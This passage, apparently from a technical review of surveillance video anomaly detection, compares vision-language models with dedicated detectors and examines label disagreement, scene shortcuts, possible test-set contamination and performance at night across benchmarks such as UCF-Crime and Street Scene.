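Dai and colleagues' method trails the weakly supervised detectors on UCF-Crime by about six points. They blame the dataset's low-resolution video, which they think current vision-language models handle badly. One of their experiments fits this explanation. When they compressed the visual input to a fifth of its size, AUC fell by 2.5 points on UCF-Crime but rose by more than two on UBnormal and ShanghaiTech, which have sharper video. They did not test the explanation directly by blurring the sharper datasets and measuring the drop. Weakly supervised detectors also benefit from training on the kinds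 of event that appear in the test, an advantage unrelated to resolution.

The results depend heavily on a training setting, the maximum length of the category list. AUC on UCF-Crime was 67.1% with at most 10 categories, 82.1% with 30 and 77.9% with 40. Average precision on XD-Violence ranged from 55.4% to 91.2% over the same settings. Someone without labelled anomaly footage would have no way to know that 30 works well.

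### Small models under one protocol

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* comes closest to directly comparing vision-language models with dedicated detectors. The researchers used LoRA to tune three vision-language models of two to four billion parameters on the 1,610 training videos of UCF-Crime, which took about 40 hours per model. They also reran LAVAD, VERA and the weakly supervised dedicated detector PEL4VAD. Each "clip" is a whole video, and each system makes one prediction per video. The vision-language models received one frame every two seconds from short videos and 32 frames spread over longer ones.

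The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives the number of test videos that fits the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Seconds per video | Test videos that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, untuned | 50% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 2.8 | 251 |
| InternVL3-2B, tuned, same prompt | 91% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned, short prompt | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 198 |
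| PEL4VAD | 87% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 290 |
| LAVAD | 77% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 4.9 | 290 |
| VERA | 64% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 3.7 | 290 |

Tuning helped the small models and made them less sensitive to prompt wording. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.82 before tuning and from 0.72 to 0.92 afterwards.

It is less certain whether the tuned model beats the dedicated detector. The researchers state that they used all 290 test videos, but the tuned model's scores are consistent with only 252, with 38 normal videos missing. The omission probably matters little, because the model flagged two of the other 112 normal videos and would have to flag 14 of the missing 38 to fall below PEL4VAD's F1. A bigger problem is that the 0.92 is the best of 12 results on the test videos, since the researchers set no separate videos aside for choosing a model and prompt. They also reduced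 PEL4VAD's graded scores to yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5. The reported AUCs exactly match those yes/no answers, so they don't measure how well its graded scores rank videos.

The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B also appears to beat PEL4VAD, but its scores are consistent with a test set of only 198 videos. Kim and colleagues tested the same model on UCF-Crime with 32 frames per video and their own prompt, and got an F1 of 0.68 because it caught only half the abnormal videos. Their system, which gives separate verdicts on the setting, the objects and the order of events, reached 0.80. They also compared their system's AUC of 86.1% with PEL4VAD's 87.3%, but they calculated the first from graded scores and copied the second from the yes/no benchmark.

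The times for the three rerun systems are unusable. They and their margins of error match, to four decimal places, the times given elsewhere in the paper for Video-LLaVA, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so someone probably pasted them from the wrong rows.

### A street with its own rules

Mumcu and colleagues ran three training-free systems and VERA on Street Scene, whose anomalies are minor infractions such as jaywalking and cycling outside the lane. They copied the Street Scene scores of two systems that learn from the scene's normal footage, as well as the UCF-Crime scores.

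| System | What it learns from | UCF-Crime AUC | Street Scene AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | Nothing | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Video labels | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | The scene's normal footage | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | The scene's normal footage | – | 0.67 |

On Street Scene, the three training-free systems fall to about 0.5, which is chance. Mumcu and colleagues did not rerun them on UCF-Crime, so a fault in their set-up could have lowered the scores, though this is less likely because three different systems failed in the same way. The prompts are a simpler explanation. LAVAD asks a language model to judge as a law enforcement agency would, and a cyclist outside a lane would rarely concern the police. An operator could write the street's rules into the prompt, but Mumcu and colleagues did not test this.

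VERA's score of 0.00 overstates its failure. VERA labeled every frame "normal", so every abnormal frame ties with every normal one. The usual rule counts a tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A true AUC of 0 would require every normal frame to score above every abnormal one, and reversing those scores would give a perfect detector. VERA still learned nothing useful about this street, even though Mumcu and colleagues trained it on all the abnormal test videos. They conclude that it cannot reason about where things happen. The yes/no readout, which discards the model's probabilities, may also be partly responsible.

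MLLM-EVAD uses a vision-language model, so the difference between the two groups in the table is whether a method uses knowledge of the scene. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLLM-EVAD works.

1. An object detector and a tracker find people and vehicles in normal footage and pair up those that are close together.
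2. The vision-language model receives two cropped images of each pair or single object, taken one second apart, and describes in a sentence what is happening.
3. The system converts the sentences to vectors and keeps a set with near-duplicates removed.
4. In new footage, an object's anomaly score is 1 minus the similarity between its description and the closest stored one.

Nobody has to retrain a network for a new scene. Street Scene's normal footage amounts to about an hour of video.

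However, the vision-language model contributed little to the 0.67, which came from combining its descriptions with T-EVAL, an older system that records the size, position and path of each object. T-EVAL alone had an AUC of 66.0%, and adding the descriptions raised it to 66.8%. Mumcu and colleagues explain that many anomalies on this street depend on direction and speed, which a short sentence leaves out. Training on the scene doesn't guarantee a high score either, since four earlier normal-only methods scored between 48% and 61%, a range that includes LAVAD's 56%.

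Descriptions help more when the anomaly is an interaction, such as a person sitting on a car. On ComplexVAD, a dataset of such events at one crossing, MLLM-EVAD used on its own found 24% of abnormal regions on the region-based measure, compared with 19% for the best earlier system. Frame-level AUC rose only from 60% to 61%.

### Cameras the system has never seen

General models need no retraining for each camera. Results on MSAD, the dataset with 14 kinds of setting, suggest how much this helps. Lin and colleagues list detectors trained for MSAD alongside UR-DMU, a weakly supervised detector applied to it without retraining.

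| System | Trained for MSAD | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGO | Yes | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| RTFM | Yes | 86.7% | 66.3% |
| UR-DMU | No | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | No | 85.9% | 76.4% |

The training-free system was almost 12 points of AUC ahead of UR-DMU, the transferred detector, and level with the detectors trained for the task. Its average precision was ten points higher than that of the trained detectors, so its highest-scoring moments were more often real events. The exact margins are uncertain because some of these figures are copied and MSAD has two test protocols, but the lead over UR-DMU is large enough to remain even if the figures are off by a fair amount.

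This argument is strong for a company that watches hundreds of sites for fights, fires and accidents. A weakly supervised detector would need abnormal footage that resembles each new setting, and most sites have none. The argument is weaker for a site mainly concerned with breaches of its own rules, as Street Scene showed.

### Speed and cost

Dawoud and colleagues compared the speeds of three training-free systems on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor. The speeds are based on every frame of footage, including those the systems skip.

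| System | XD-Violence test set | UCF-Crime test set | Frames of footage per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAD | 71.4 hours | 33.9 hours | 9 |
| Lin and colleagues | 19.4 hours | 9.2 hours | 33 |
| Dawoud and colleagues | 14.8 hours | 7.8 hours | 39–44 |

The UCF-Crime test set lasts about ten hours, and LAVAD takes more than three times that long to process it. It examines one frame in 16 and takes 1.8 seconds for each. The other two systems only just keep up with a live camera. At 39 frames a second, one A100 can serve 1.3 cameras running at 30 frames a second, so a hundred cameras would need about 76 A100s.

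MoG-VLM saves time by processing one frame per second, and three when the movement is unusual for that video. It examines the preceding second or so in full only if a frame looks suspicious. The saving on quiet footage is limited because the fixed work, one frame per second plus regular descriptions of short windows, takes 6.1 of the 7.8 hours on UCF-Crime. The method also misses anomalies that move like everything else. On a ShanghaiTech video of a skater among pedestrians, the motion trigger added nothing because skating resembled walking too closely.

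The tuned InternVL3-2B needs far less computing time, at 2.8 seconds per video on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards. An average UCF-Crime test video lasts about two minutes, so the model examines roughly one frame every four seconds and gives one verdict at the end. This suits searching recordings better than raising live alarms, and the model can miss a quick theft that happens between two frames. Kim and colleagues show this kind of failure in their own system, which also needs several model calls plus object detection and tracking for each video. MLLM-EVAD needs even more computation because it runs a query for every object or pair it describes, and its developers name slow inference as an obstacle to live use.

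Dedicated detectors probably need much less compute, since they produce a score without generating text, but none of these comparisons shows how much less. The only time given for a dedicated detector is 2.5 seconds for PEL4VAD, and the same time is given for Video-LLaVA.

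## How far can the benchmark labels and scenes be trusted?

The scores in earlier sections depend on the frame labels being correct and the test scenes being a fair sample, and neither is a safe assumption. People who relabel the standard test videos disagree about which frames are abnormal. Some detectors that rarely raise false alarms on the test set raise many on harmless videos that show the scene of a crime from their training data.

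### Four rounds of labels

Liu and colleagues, who designed the latency-aware metric described earlier, also collected new start and end times for the events in the abnormal test videos of UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD. Including the original labels, each dataset then had four rounds of annotation. One of the UCF-Crime rounds came from an earlier paper, and a different person did each of the others. The new annotators had each dataset's definitions and knew that every video contained an event, so they only had to decide when it happened.

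Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that annotators would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that give a frame the same label, averaged over all frames. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The other rows of the table give the standard deviation between annotators, as a median over videos.

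| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Spread in start time | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Spread in end time | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |
| Spread in total abnormal time | 6.56 s | 5.39 s | 1.32 s |

Suppose two annotators with a kappa of 0.51 each mark 20% of the frames as abnormal. They agree on 84% of frames, compared with the 68% expected by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). Most of that agreement is on frames that neither marks as abnormal. Of the frames that at least one of them marks, both mark only 44%. Treating one annotator's marks as a detector's alarms and the other's as the truth would give an F1 of 0.61.

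Annotators mostly agree on when an event begins. They differ over whether the aftermath counts, such as a victim lying on the ground after the attacker has left, and over whether to mark a whole event or only its most striking moments. The second disagreement probably explains why annotators of XD-Violence chose fairly close end times but marked different total amounts of abnormal time.

The original UCF-Crime labels seem narrow. Random scores have an average precision of 0.075 with the original labels and 0.135 when averaged over the four labeling rounds. Since random average precision roughly equals prevalence, the three later rounds must have marked about 15% of frames as abnormal on average, twice the original share. Some detections that earlier papers counted as false alarms on UCF-Crime would therefore be correct under another annotator's labels.

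### Thefts that look like shopping

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the videos in UCF-Crime match their labels. A separate group of annotators sorted all 950 abnormal videos into the 13 crime categories or "normal", without knowing that every video came from the abnormal half of the dataset. They judged at least 30% of the videos in each of the stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories to be normal.

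In one of these videos, a person puts clothes into a bag and walks out of the frame. They may have stolen the clothes or paid at a till that the camera doesn't cover. In another, several people carry things out of a house, with no sign of a break-in. Liu and colleagues accept that crimes took place, but a viewer can't tell that from the footage.

A system that answers "normal" to such a video is marked wrong even if its reading of the footage is reasonable. This may partly explain the low shoplifting scores in the previous section, since careful human viewers might have missed several of those thefts too. A weakly supervised detector trained on these videos also learns that putting clothes in a bag is a sign of crime.

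Liu and colleagues left the three categories out of their UCF-Crime comparisons, which seems to have helped the training-free system more than the trained one. LAVAD's AUC is 80.3% in the published comparisons and 85.6% in theirs, while VadCLIP's goes from 88.0% to 88.9%. Differences between the runs may account for part of this, but it makes sense that a detector trained on UCF-Crime would do better on its ambiguous thefts, since it has learned how the dataset labels them.

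### Rankings that depend on the annotator

Liu and colleagues propose computing AUC and average precision separately for each round of labels and averaging the results. They rejected a majority vote because it discards information. The table shows how averaging changes the results on UCF-Crime for seven of the ten systems they ran. The last two also used more detailed labels in training.

| System | AUC, original labels | AUC, averaged | AP, original labels | AP, averaged |
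|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.135 |
| LAVAD (training-free) | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.336 | 0.446 |
| PEL4VAD | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.305 | 0.439 |
| UR-DMU | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.275 | 0.442 |
| CLIP-TSA | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.272 | 0.470 |
| VadCLIP | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.254 | 0.486 |
| GlanceVAD | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.558 |
| Holmes-VAU | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.321 | 0.547 |

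LAVAD has a higher average precision than VadCLIP with the original labels (0.336 against 0.254) but a lower one with the averaged labels (0.446 against 0.486). Among the eight systems without additional labels, switching to the averaged labels moves LAVAD from first to third and VadCLIP from sixth to first.

All the average precision figures rise with prevalence, so comparing them with random scores is fairer. LAVAD falls from 4.5 to 3.3 times the random score, while VadCLIP rises from 3.4 to 3.6 times. GlanceVAD's AUC falls by three points and Holmes-VAU's rises by two, so their order reverses too. Liu and colleagues suspect that the systems that do worse have fitted the original annotators' habits.

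They give no confidence intervals, and the test set has fewer than 290 videos, so the new ranking may be no more reliable than the old one. Averaging also combines different ideas of what an event includes. An operator who wants an alert for the attack but not for the crowd that gathers afterwards would prefer the narrower labels. The ranking is steadier where annotators agree more. On XD-Violence, for example, VadCLIP's average precision is far higher than LAVAD's with both sets of labels.

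### Detectors that learn the place

Another weakness of web collections such as UCF-Crime is that people upload footage of a robbery in a shop but seldom of the ordinary afternoon before it. If a dataset shows a van exploding at a petrol station but no van refuelling there and driving off, a detector can learn that petrol stations are abnormal. The standard test set won't reveal this, because its scenes differ from those in training.

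ShanghaiTech has both normal and abnormal videos of the same places, so Liu and colleagues used it to build a test designed to mislead detectors. They divided its 13 scenes as follows.

| Set | Scenes with normal videos | Scenes with abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–6 | 7–10 |
| Easy test | 11–13 | 11–13 |
| Hard test | 7–10 | 1–6 |

After training on the first set, PEL4VAD had an AUC of 94.55% on the easy test and 16.35% on the hard test. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.38% of normal frames on the easy test and 44.10% on the hard test. Guessing would give an AUC of about 50%, so the hard-test result means that the detector usually scored a normal frame from a "bad" place above an abnormal frame from a "good" one.

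PEL4VAD did well on the easy test, which used places it had never seen, so it had learned something about the events. But when place and event conflicted, its predictions usually followed the place. This shortcut was unusually easy to learn because there were only ten training scenes and place matched label perfectly. UCF-Crime has many more scenes, so the effect there could be much weaker.

Liu and colleagues made harmless videos of the crime scenes in the UCF-Crime and MSAD training sets using image-to-video models, which turn a still picture into a moving clip. From each chosen training video, they took one sharp frame without the abnormal event and wrote a prompt for an ordinary activity. They generated a clip from these, then extended it by generating a second clip from its last frame. One video replaces an explosion with a cleaner walking around, and another replaces a fire with a corgi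 walking into the room. They made 100 of these hard-normal videos for UCF-Crime (UCF-HN), each about 15 seconds long, and 67 for MSAD (MSAD-HN), each about 10 seconds long.

All these videos are harmless, so every alarm is false. The table gives the weakly supervised detectors' false-alarm rates at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | UCF-Crime test | UCF-HN | MSAD test | MSAD-HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
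| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% | – | – |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| PEL4VAD | 0.5% | 56.2% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% | 7.7% | 86.6% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% | 56.5% | 100% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 70.0% |

Every detector does worse on the hard-normal videos, and its ordinary false-alarm rate is a poor predictor of how much worse. PEL4VAD has the lowest false-alarm rate on the UCF-Crime test set but flags more than half of UCF-HN. The detectors also rank differently on the two hard-normal sets, so the test doesn't reliably show which detector is least affected.

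Liu and colleagues also compared versions of UR-DMU trained with more precise labels, and conclude that such labels reduce the problem. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-alarm rate on UCF-HN was 17.1% with video labels, 12.9% with one marked moment per event and 0% with labels for every frame. At 0.5, the rates were 18.0%, 21.9% and 13.6%, so marking one moment per event led to more false alarms than video labels did.

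### Is generated video a fair test?

The false alarms might come from the generated video itself and have little to do with the scene. Generated clips may have unnatural motion or textures, and they are sharper than most UCF-Crime footage. A detector trained only on real video could react to any of these differences.

Liu and colleagues tested the realism of the generated videos by measuring how far their features lie from those of the real test videos. The Fréchet video distance, where lower is closer, was 530 for UCF-HN and 461 for MSAD-HN, compared with 698 for the animated videos of UBnormal. Scoring better than animation is weak evidence of realism, though, and without the distance between two sets of real surveillance footage it is hard to say how close 530 is.

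There is some evidence that generated clips stand out. In *Pseudo Anomalies Are All You Need*, Hashimoto, Nishimura and colleagues (2025) made abnormal videos from normal images to train detectors, and had to correct for the clips' "excessive spatiotemporal magnitude". If harmless generated clips have the same fault, it could affect RTFM and MGFN, which treat strong features as a sign of abnormality.

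Running the same generator on frames from normal training videos would separate the two explanations. If detectors raised few false alarms on those clips but many on UCF-HN, the scene would be the cause. Liu and colleagues did not include this control. The ShanghaiTech experiment used only real video, so the evidence that detectors can learn places doesn't depend on the generator. But the 44% for VadCLIP and the 100% for CLIP-TSA are best read as upper estimates of the effect. They also describe the least favourable case, a camera in the same place as a training crime. A shop that only resembles that place should cause fewer false alarms.

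### Normal-only detectors on another camera

Normal-only detectors depend on the scene by design, and Rashidi (2026) measured how much in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*. The simple test detector used a pretrained image model to turn each whole frame into a vector, and its anomaly score was 1 minus the average similarity to the five closest normal training frames. Rashidi trained it on one of four pedestrian datasets (UCSD Ped1, UCSD Ped2, CUHK Avenue and ShanghaiTech) and tested it on all four, with each of four image models.

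The average AUC was 0.704 on the dataset used for training and 0.499 on the others, which is chance. DINOv2, the image model with the best same-dataset average, also lost the most when the scene changed. Rashidi's ShanghaiTech test set has 71,030 frames, 5.9% of them abnormal, while the usual test set has about 40,700 frames, 41% of them abnormal, so the figures for that dataset need caution. Neither leaving it out (0.707 against 0.505) nor replacing the similarity score with a different distance measure changes the result much.

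Rashidi's argument that real surveillance always means a new camera holds for a company that wants to install one finished detector everywhere. Other users can easily record ordinary footage from a new camera, and under the one-scene definition of an anomaly a detector ought to learn from it. The same-dataset result is more worrying for them, because even on familiar scenes the detector flagged about 26,400 of 36,000 frames an hour to catch 90% of abnormal frames. Newer normal-only detectors look at individual people and vehicles instead of whole frames and should do better.

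### Vision-language models and misleading objects

A training-free vision-language model has not been trained to detect anomalies on UCF-Crime, so it can't have learned from that task that one particular shop is "abnormal". Its shortcuts come from pretraining. In *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how often objects appear in pretraining data together with phrases about normal or abnormal events. They found that the models rely on these pairings and make mistakes when a familiar object appears in the wrong context, which they call a form of hallucination. For example, a model whose pretraining data mentions knives mostly in text about attacks might flag a cook at work.

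Their remedy, VAD-DPO, trains the model on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning. It builds on direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. In its standard form the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [g(preferred answer) − g(rejected answer)]),

where g is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. Since the two clips look similar, the model can't get both right by recognising the objects in them. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and report better detection and reasoning, particularly where the answer depends on the scene.

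Matched pairs are also a better test than harmless videos alone. A model that answers "normal" to everything, as some in the section on general models nearly do, would get a perfect score on UCF-HN but be right only half the time on matched pairs.

*AnomalyCraft-700K* (2026) applies this idea to generated video at large scale. Its harmless clips keep the visual signs of a crime or accident, such as flames for arson or a gathering crowd for a riot, but the event is normal because of permission, a work purpose, a rule, a controlled process or a harmless outcome. In the harmless version of shoplifting, a shopper puts goods into a bag while staff supervise. The staff must be visible, which avoids the problem with UCF-Crime's thefts. The abnormal clips are also generated, so a detector can't separate the two groups by spotting generated video, as it might with UCF-HN.

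### Events that are abnormal only in context

*CUEBENCH* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is built around events whose meaning depends on the circumstances. It has 2,950 YouTube videos and 32 kinds of event. Eighteen kinds, such as vandalism, are always abnormal. The other 14, such as climbing or crossing a road, are abnormal only in some contexts. For example, crossing on a zebra crossing with a green light is normal, but jaywalking is not. Each label is therefore a triplet of event, scene and attribute. Of the 1,443 different triplets, 840 are always abnormal, 409 are abnormal because of the context and 194 are normal because of it.

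In one task, a model lists the triplets in a video and gives each an anomaly score. Yu and colleagues compare the text of each answer with the correct answer (the "text match" below). Because an answer can be worded like the correct one and still be seriously wrong, they also place each answer in a tree of categories, whose first branch separates normal from abnormal, and subtract more points the farther it is from the correct place. The last column gives the overlap between predicted and labelled times in a different task, marking when anomalies happen.

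| Model | Text match | Place in the tree | Overlap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.6 | 3.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.3 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| CUE-R1 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tuned on the benchmark) | 61.3 | 13.6 | 35.2 |

It isn't clear that context explains these low scores, because Yu and colleagues don't report the always-abnormal and context-dependent events separately, and a model might fail equally on both. The answer format also plays a part. The larger Qwen model does much worse than the smaller one, and it also scores far lower on following the required answer structure (27 against 63 when marking times). Even the tuned model's overlap of 35% is modest. The average anomaly lasts 25 seconds and the average video 67, so marking the whole of a video that contains one anomaly would give very roughly 38%.

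The benchmark also has far more abnormal triplets (1,249) than normal ones (194), so it reveals little about false alarms. The extended version, *CueBench* (2025), acknowledges that ideas of normal behaviour on YouTube may reflect particular cultures, and that the 14 context-dependent events leave out lighting and weather. Much of the footage, including clips from phones and vehicles, differs from surveillance video. For the task of predicting what happens next, Yu and colleagues chose 81 videos from fixed surveillance cameras.

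### Could the models have trained on the test videos?

UCF-Crime and XD-Violence took many of their videos from YouTube, and both have been public for years. Developers train vision-language models on huge amounts of web video and text, so some test videos may be in that data. Frame labels are less likely to be there, but a title such as "shoplifter caught on camera" would reveal that the video contains a crime. Training on such titles could raise pooled AUC more than within-video AUC, because pooled AUC also depends on recognising which videos contain crimes.

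There is little evidence on whether vision-language models have memorised UCF-Crime from their pre-training data. Lin and colleagues describe MSAD, which dates from 2024, as "less likely to overlap with pre-train data". If their training-free system had memorised UCF-Crime, it should do worse on MSAD, relative to detectors trained separately for each dataset, than on UCF-Crime, but it didn't clearly do so. Its AUC was 1.6 points higher on MSAD, while the AUC of the trained detectors RTFM and EGO rose by 3.4 and 5.6 points and that of MGFN fell by 2.0.

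This is weak reassurance because MSAD's videos also come from the web, and VideoLLaMA3, the vision-language model in Lin and colleagues' system, is newer than MSAD. The two datasets also differ in difficulty and video quality. The researchers filmed Street Scene's footage themselves, but the poor results on it don't settle the matter because the dataset's local rules are enough to explain them.

Test videos can also enter a model's training data through other datasets that reuse them. HIVAU-70k, a collection of anomaly videos with written descriptions, draws on existing public datasets, including UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. If a developer added such a collection to a general model's training data without removing the test videos, the model would be trained on both the videos and descriptions of what is wrong in them.

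Prompts can also carry information about a test set, and this effect can be measured. Lin and colleagues ask about "suspicious or potentially criminal" activities on UCF-Crime and "suspicious or violent" ones on XD-Violence. Without these hints, AUC fell from 84.3% to 82.9% on UCF-Crime and from 91.3% to 90.7% on XD-Violence. Measuring the effect of pretraining would require footage recorded after the model's training data was collected, with events and video quality similar to those in the older test set. Clearly lower performance on the new footage would suggest that the model had seen the old videos.

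## How much worse is detection at night?

Published scores on surveillance anomalies almost always pool day and night footage, so the size of the gap is unknown. On related tasks, such as spotting a person in simulated images or classifying road accidents, vision-language models usually do worse in the dark, in some tests by 20 points of accuracy or more. But in a study of traffic cameras, the gap disappeared when the day and night scenes contained the same mix of events, and a wolf detector got a higher F1 at night than by day.

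### What the camera records after dark

At night a camera collects less light, so it keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, and amplifies the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Headlights and street lamps wash out parts of the picture, and a person in dark clothes may differ from the wall behind them by only a few shades of grey.

Many security cameras switch to infrared after dark. They light the scene with light that people can't see and record without colour, so a red jacket and a green one can look the same. The infrared lamp's range is short, about 15 metres for the ordinary surveillance camera used in *ShadowWolf* (Dede and Förster, 2025), so a fight 30 metres away may be too dark to make out in the video.

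Models also have few dark examples to learn from. Zhang, Doughty and Snoek (2022), in *Day2Dark*, measured the brightness of videos in several collections used to train activity recognisers:

brightness = average over all pixels of (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue).

(The paper gives blue a weight of 0.144, but the weights add up to 1 with the standard 0.114.) Each colour runs from 0 to 255, and videos filmed in the dark usually have a brightness score below 40. Only 4.4% of the videos in Kinetics-400, a widely used collection, are that dark. Two recognisers with different designs did much worse on these videos. Very bright videos are also rare in training, yet performance held up on them, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Low contrast also removes information that the models use.

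Anyone could use this formula to split an existing surveillance dataset's test scores by brightness. The formula would misclassify some infrared footage, which can be bright even when the scene is dark. Infrared frames are easy to find, though, because their red, green and blue values are equal.

### Few benchmarks record the lighting

Street Scene contains only daytime footage, and the usual scores on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence combine all lighting conditions into one figure. *ExtrAnom* (Sangeeta, Dogra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 500 normal videos and 501 videos of crimes against women, such as stalking, harassment and chain snatching. It classifies 8% of the abnormal videos, about 40, as low-light.

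The ExtrAnom paper doesn't report detection scores by lighting, and its test set is too small for such scores to be reliable. About eight of its 101 abnormal videos would be low-light. VadCLIP, the weakly supervised detector, reached an AUC of 70.9% after training on ExtrAnom, compared with 88.0% on UCF-Crime. Darkness is only one possible reason for the difference, since ExtrAnom also has different crimes, more distant views and footage from phones.

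Even in a larger version of the dataset, a simple comparison of dark and bright videos would partly compare stalking with chain-snatching. About 13% of the stalking videos are low-light, but only 4% of the chain-snatching videos are. The stalking videos are also longer, averaging 19 seconds compared with six for chain-snatching.

For dedicated detectors, the evidence on lighting is mostly anecdotal. *Alert-CLIP*, which adapts the image-and-text model CLIP to anomaly detection, gives an example from UCF-Crime of an assault in a dark, narrow corridor. The model's attention spreads over edges in the background instead of the people, and it underestimates how abnormal the scene is. The paper reports that many of its worst results come from footage that is nearly dark, blurred or heavily compressed, but it gives no scores by lighting. The training data also excludes 25 of 4,237 candidate videos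 for faults that included severe lighting problems. That is too few to matter much, but a test set cleaned in the same way would leave out some of the footage on which detectors are most likely to fail.

### Spotting a person in simulated darkness

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of lighting on a simpler task, deciding whether a person is visible in a still image. Yee and colleagues rendered images of one person outdoors as a typical fixed security camera would record them, at distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres and in morning, noon, evening and midnight lighting. A person 1.7 metres tall is about 320 pixels high at the shortest distance and 75 at the longest. They also used software to make a "night-vision" version of the midnight images, without simulating an infrared lamp. They tested 17 vision-language models and YOLO11x, a conventional object detector.

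People labelled 2,000 images as showing a visible person or not, so that models would not be penalised for missing someone no human could see. A classifier trained on these labels was about 90% accurate and labelled the rest of the night images. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the three distances.

| Model | Accuracy, day | Accuracy, night | Accuracy, night-vision | F1, night | F1, night-vision |
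|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 76.4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 79.0% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 99.5% | 77.0% | 85.8% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5% | 78.8% | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Accuracy fell by 19 to 25 percentage points at night for all six models. The daytime figures are somewhat inflated because every daytime image seems to count as showing a visible person, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% by day but not at night, when the right answer is sometimes "no".

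No model reached an average F1 of 0.8 at night, but Yee and colleagues go too far in concluding that all the vision-language models become effectively unusable. Their F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "visible" and "not visible", and it depends heavily on the mix of labels. Gemma-3n-E4B's night F1 rose with distance, from 0.59 at 5.4 metres to 0.72 at 10.8 metres and 0.81 at 23 metres, even though a person is harder to see from farther away.

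The label mix alone can produce this pattern. One small model answered "no" to nearly every night image, and its accuracy implies that nobody was visible in about 8% of the images at 5.4 metres and 33% at 23 metres. With that mix, a model that recognised 75% of visible people and correctly answered "no" to 95% of the other images at both distances would be about 77% accurate at 5.4 metres and 82% accurate at 23 metres.

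| Share of images with nobody visible | F1 for "visible" | F1 for "not visible" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 33% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When almost every image has a visible person, the images where the model misses someone far outnumber the images with nobody visible, so most of its "no" answers are wrong. The averaged F1 is therefore a poor way to judge whether a system works at night.

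Distance can matter as much as darkness. GPT-4o mini recognised 99% of people at 5.4 metres by day and 74% at 23 metres. Its night accuracy was 69% at 5.4 metres and 60% at 23 metres. The gap between day and night was therefore 30 percentage points at the shorter distance and 14 at the longer one, too different to summarise in a single figure.

Yee and colleagues also asked the models to name the person's action, such as kicking, choking or sneaking. This task is closer to anomaly detection, but they report its scores only by distance.

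### Nineteen night scenes

*When Language and Vision Meet Road Safety* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called SeeUnsafe on real footage from overhead traffic cameras. The system gives GPT-4o nine frames of a video in three groups, asks whether each group shows normal traffic, a near-miss or a collision, and keeps the most serious answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the dataset's 19 night scenes with a near-miss or a collision to 19 scenes drawn at random from 126 daytime ones, and repeated the draw 200 times.

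The system classified 42% of the night scenes correctly, compared with 68% of the daytime scenes. But only six of the 19 night scenes were collisions, while 100 of the 126 daytime scenes were. GPT-4o recognised nearly all collisions and hardly any near-misses, both by day and at night.

| Scenes | Correct at night | Correct by day |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 15% (2 of 13) | 10% |
| Collisions | 100% (6 of 6) | 90% |
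| All, as reported | 42% (8 of 19) | 68% |
| All, if the daytime scenes had the night mix | 42% | 36% |

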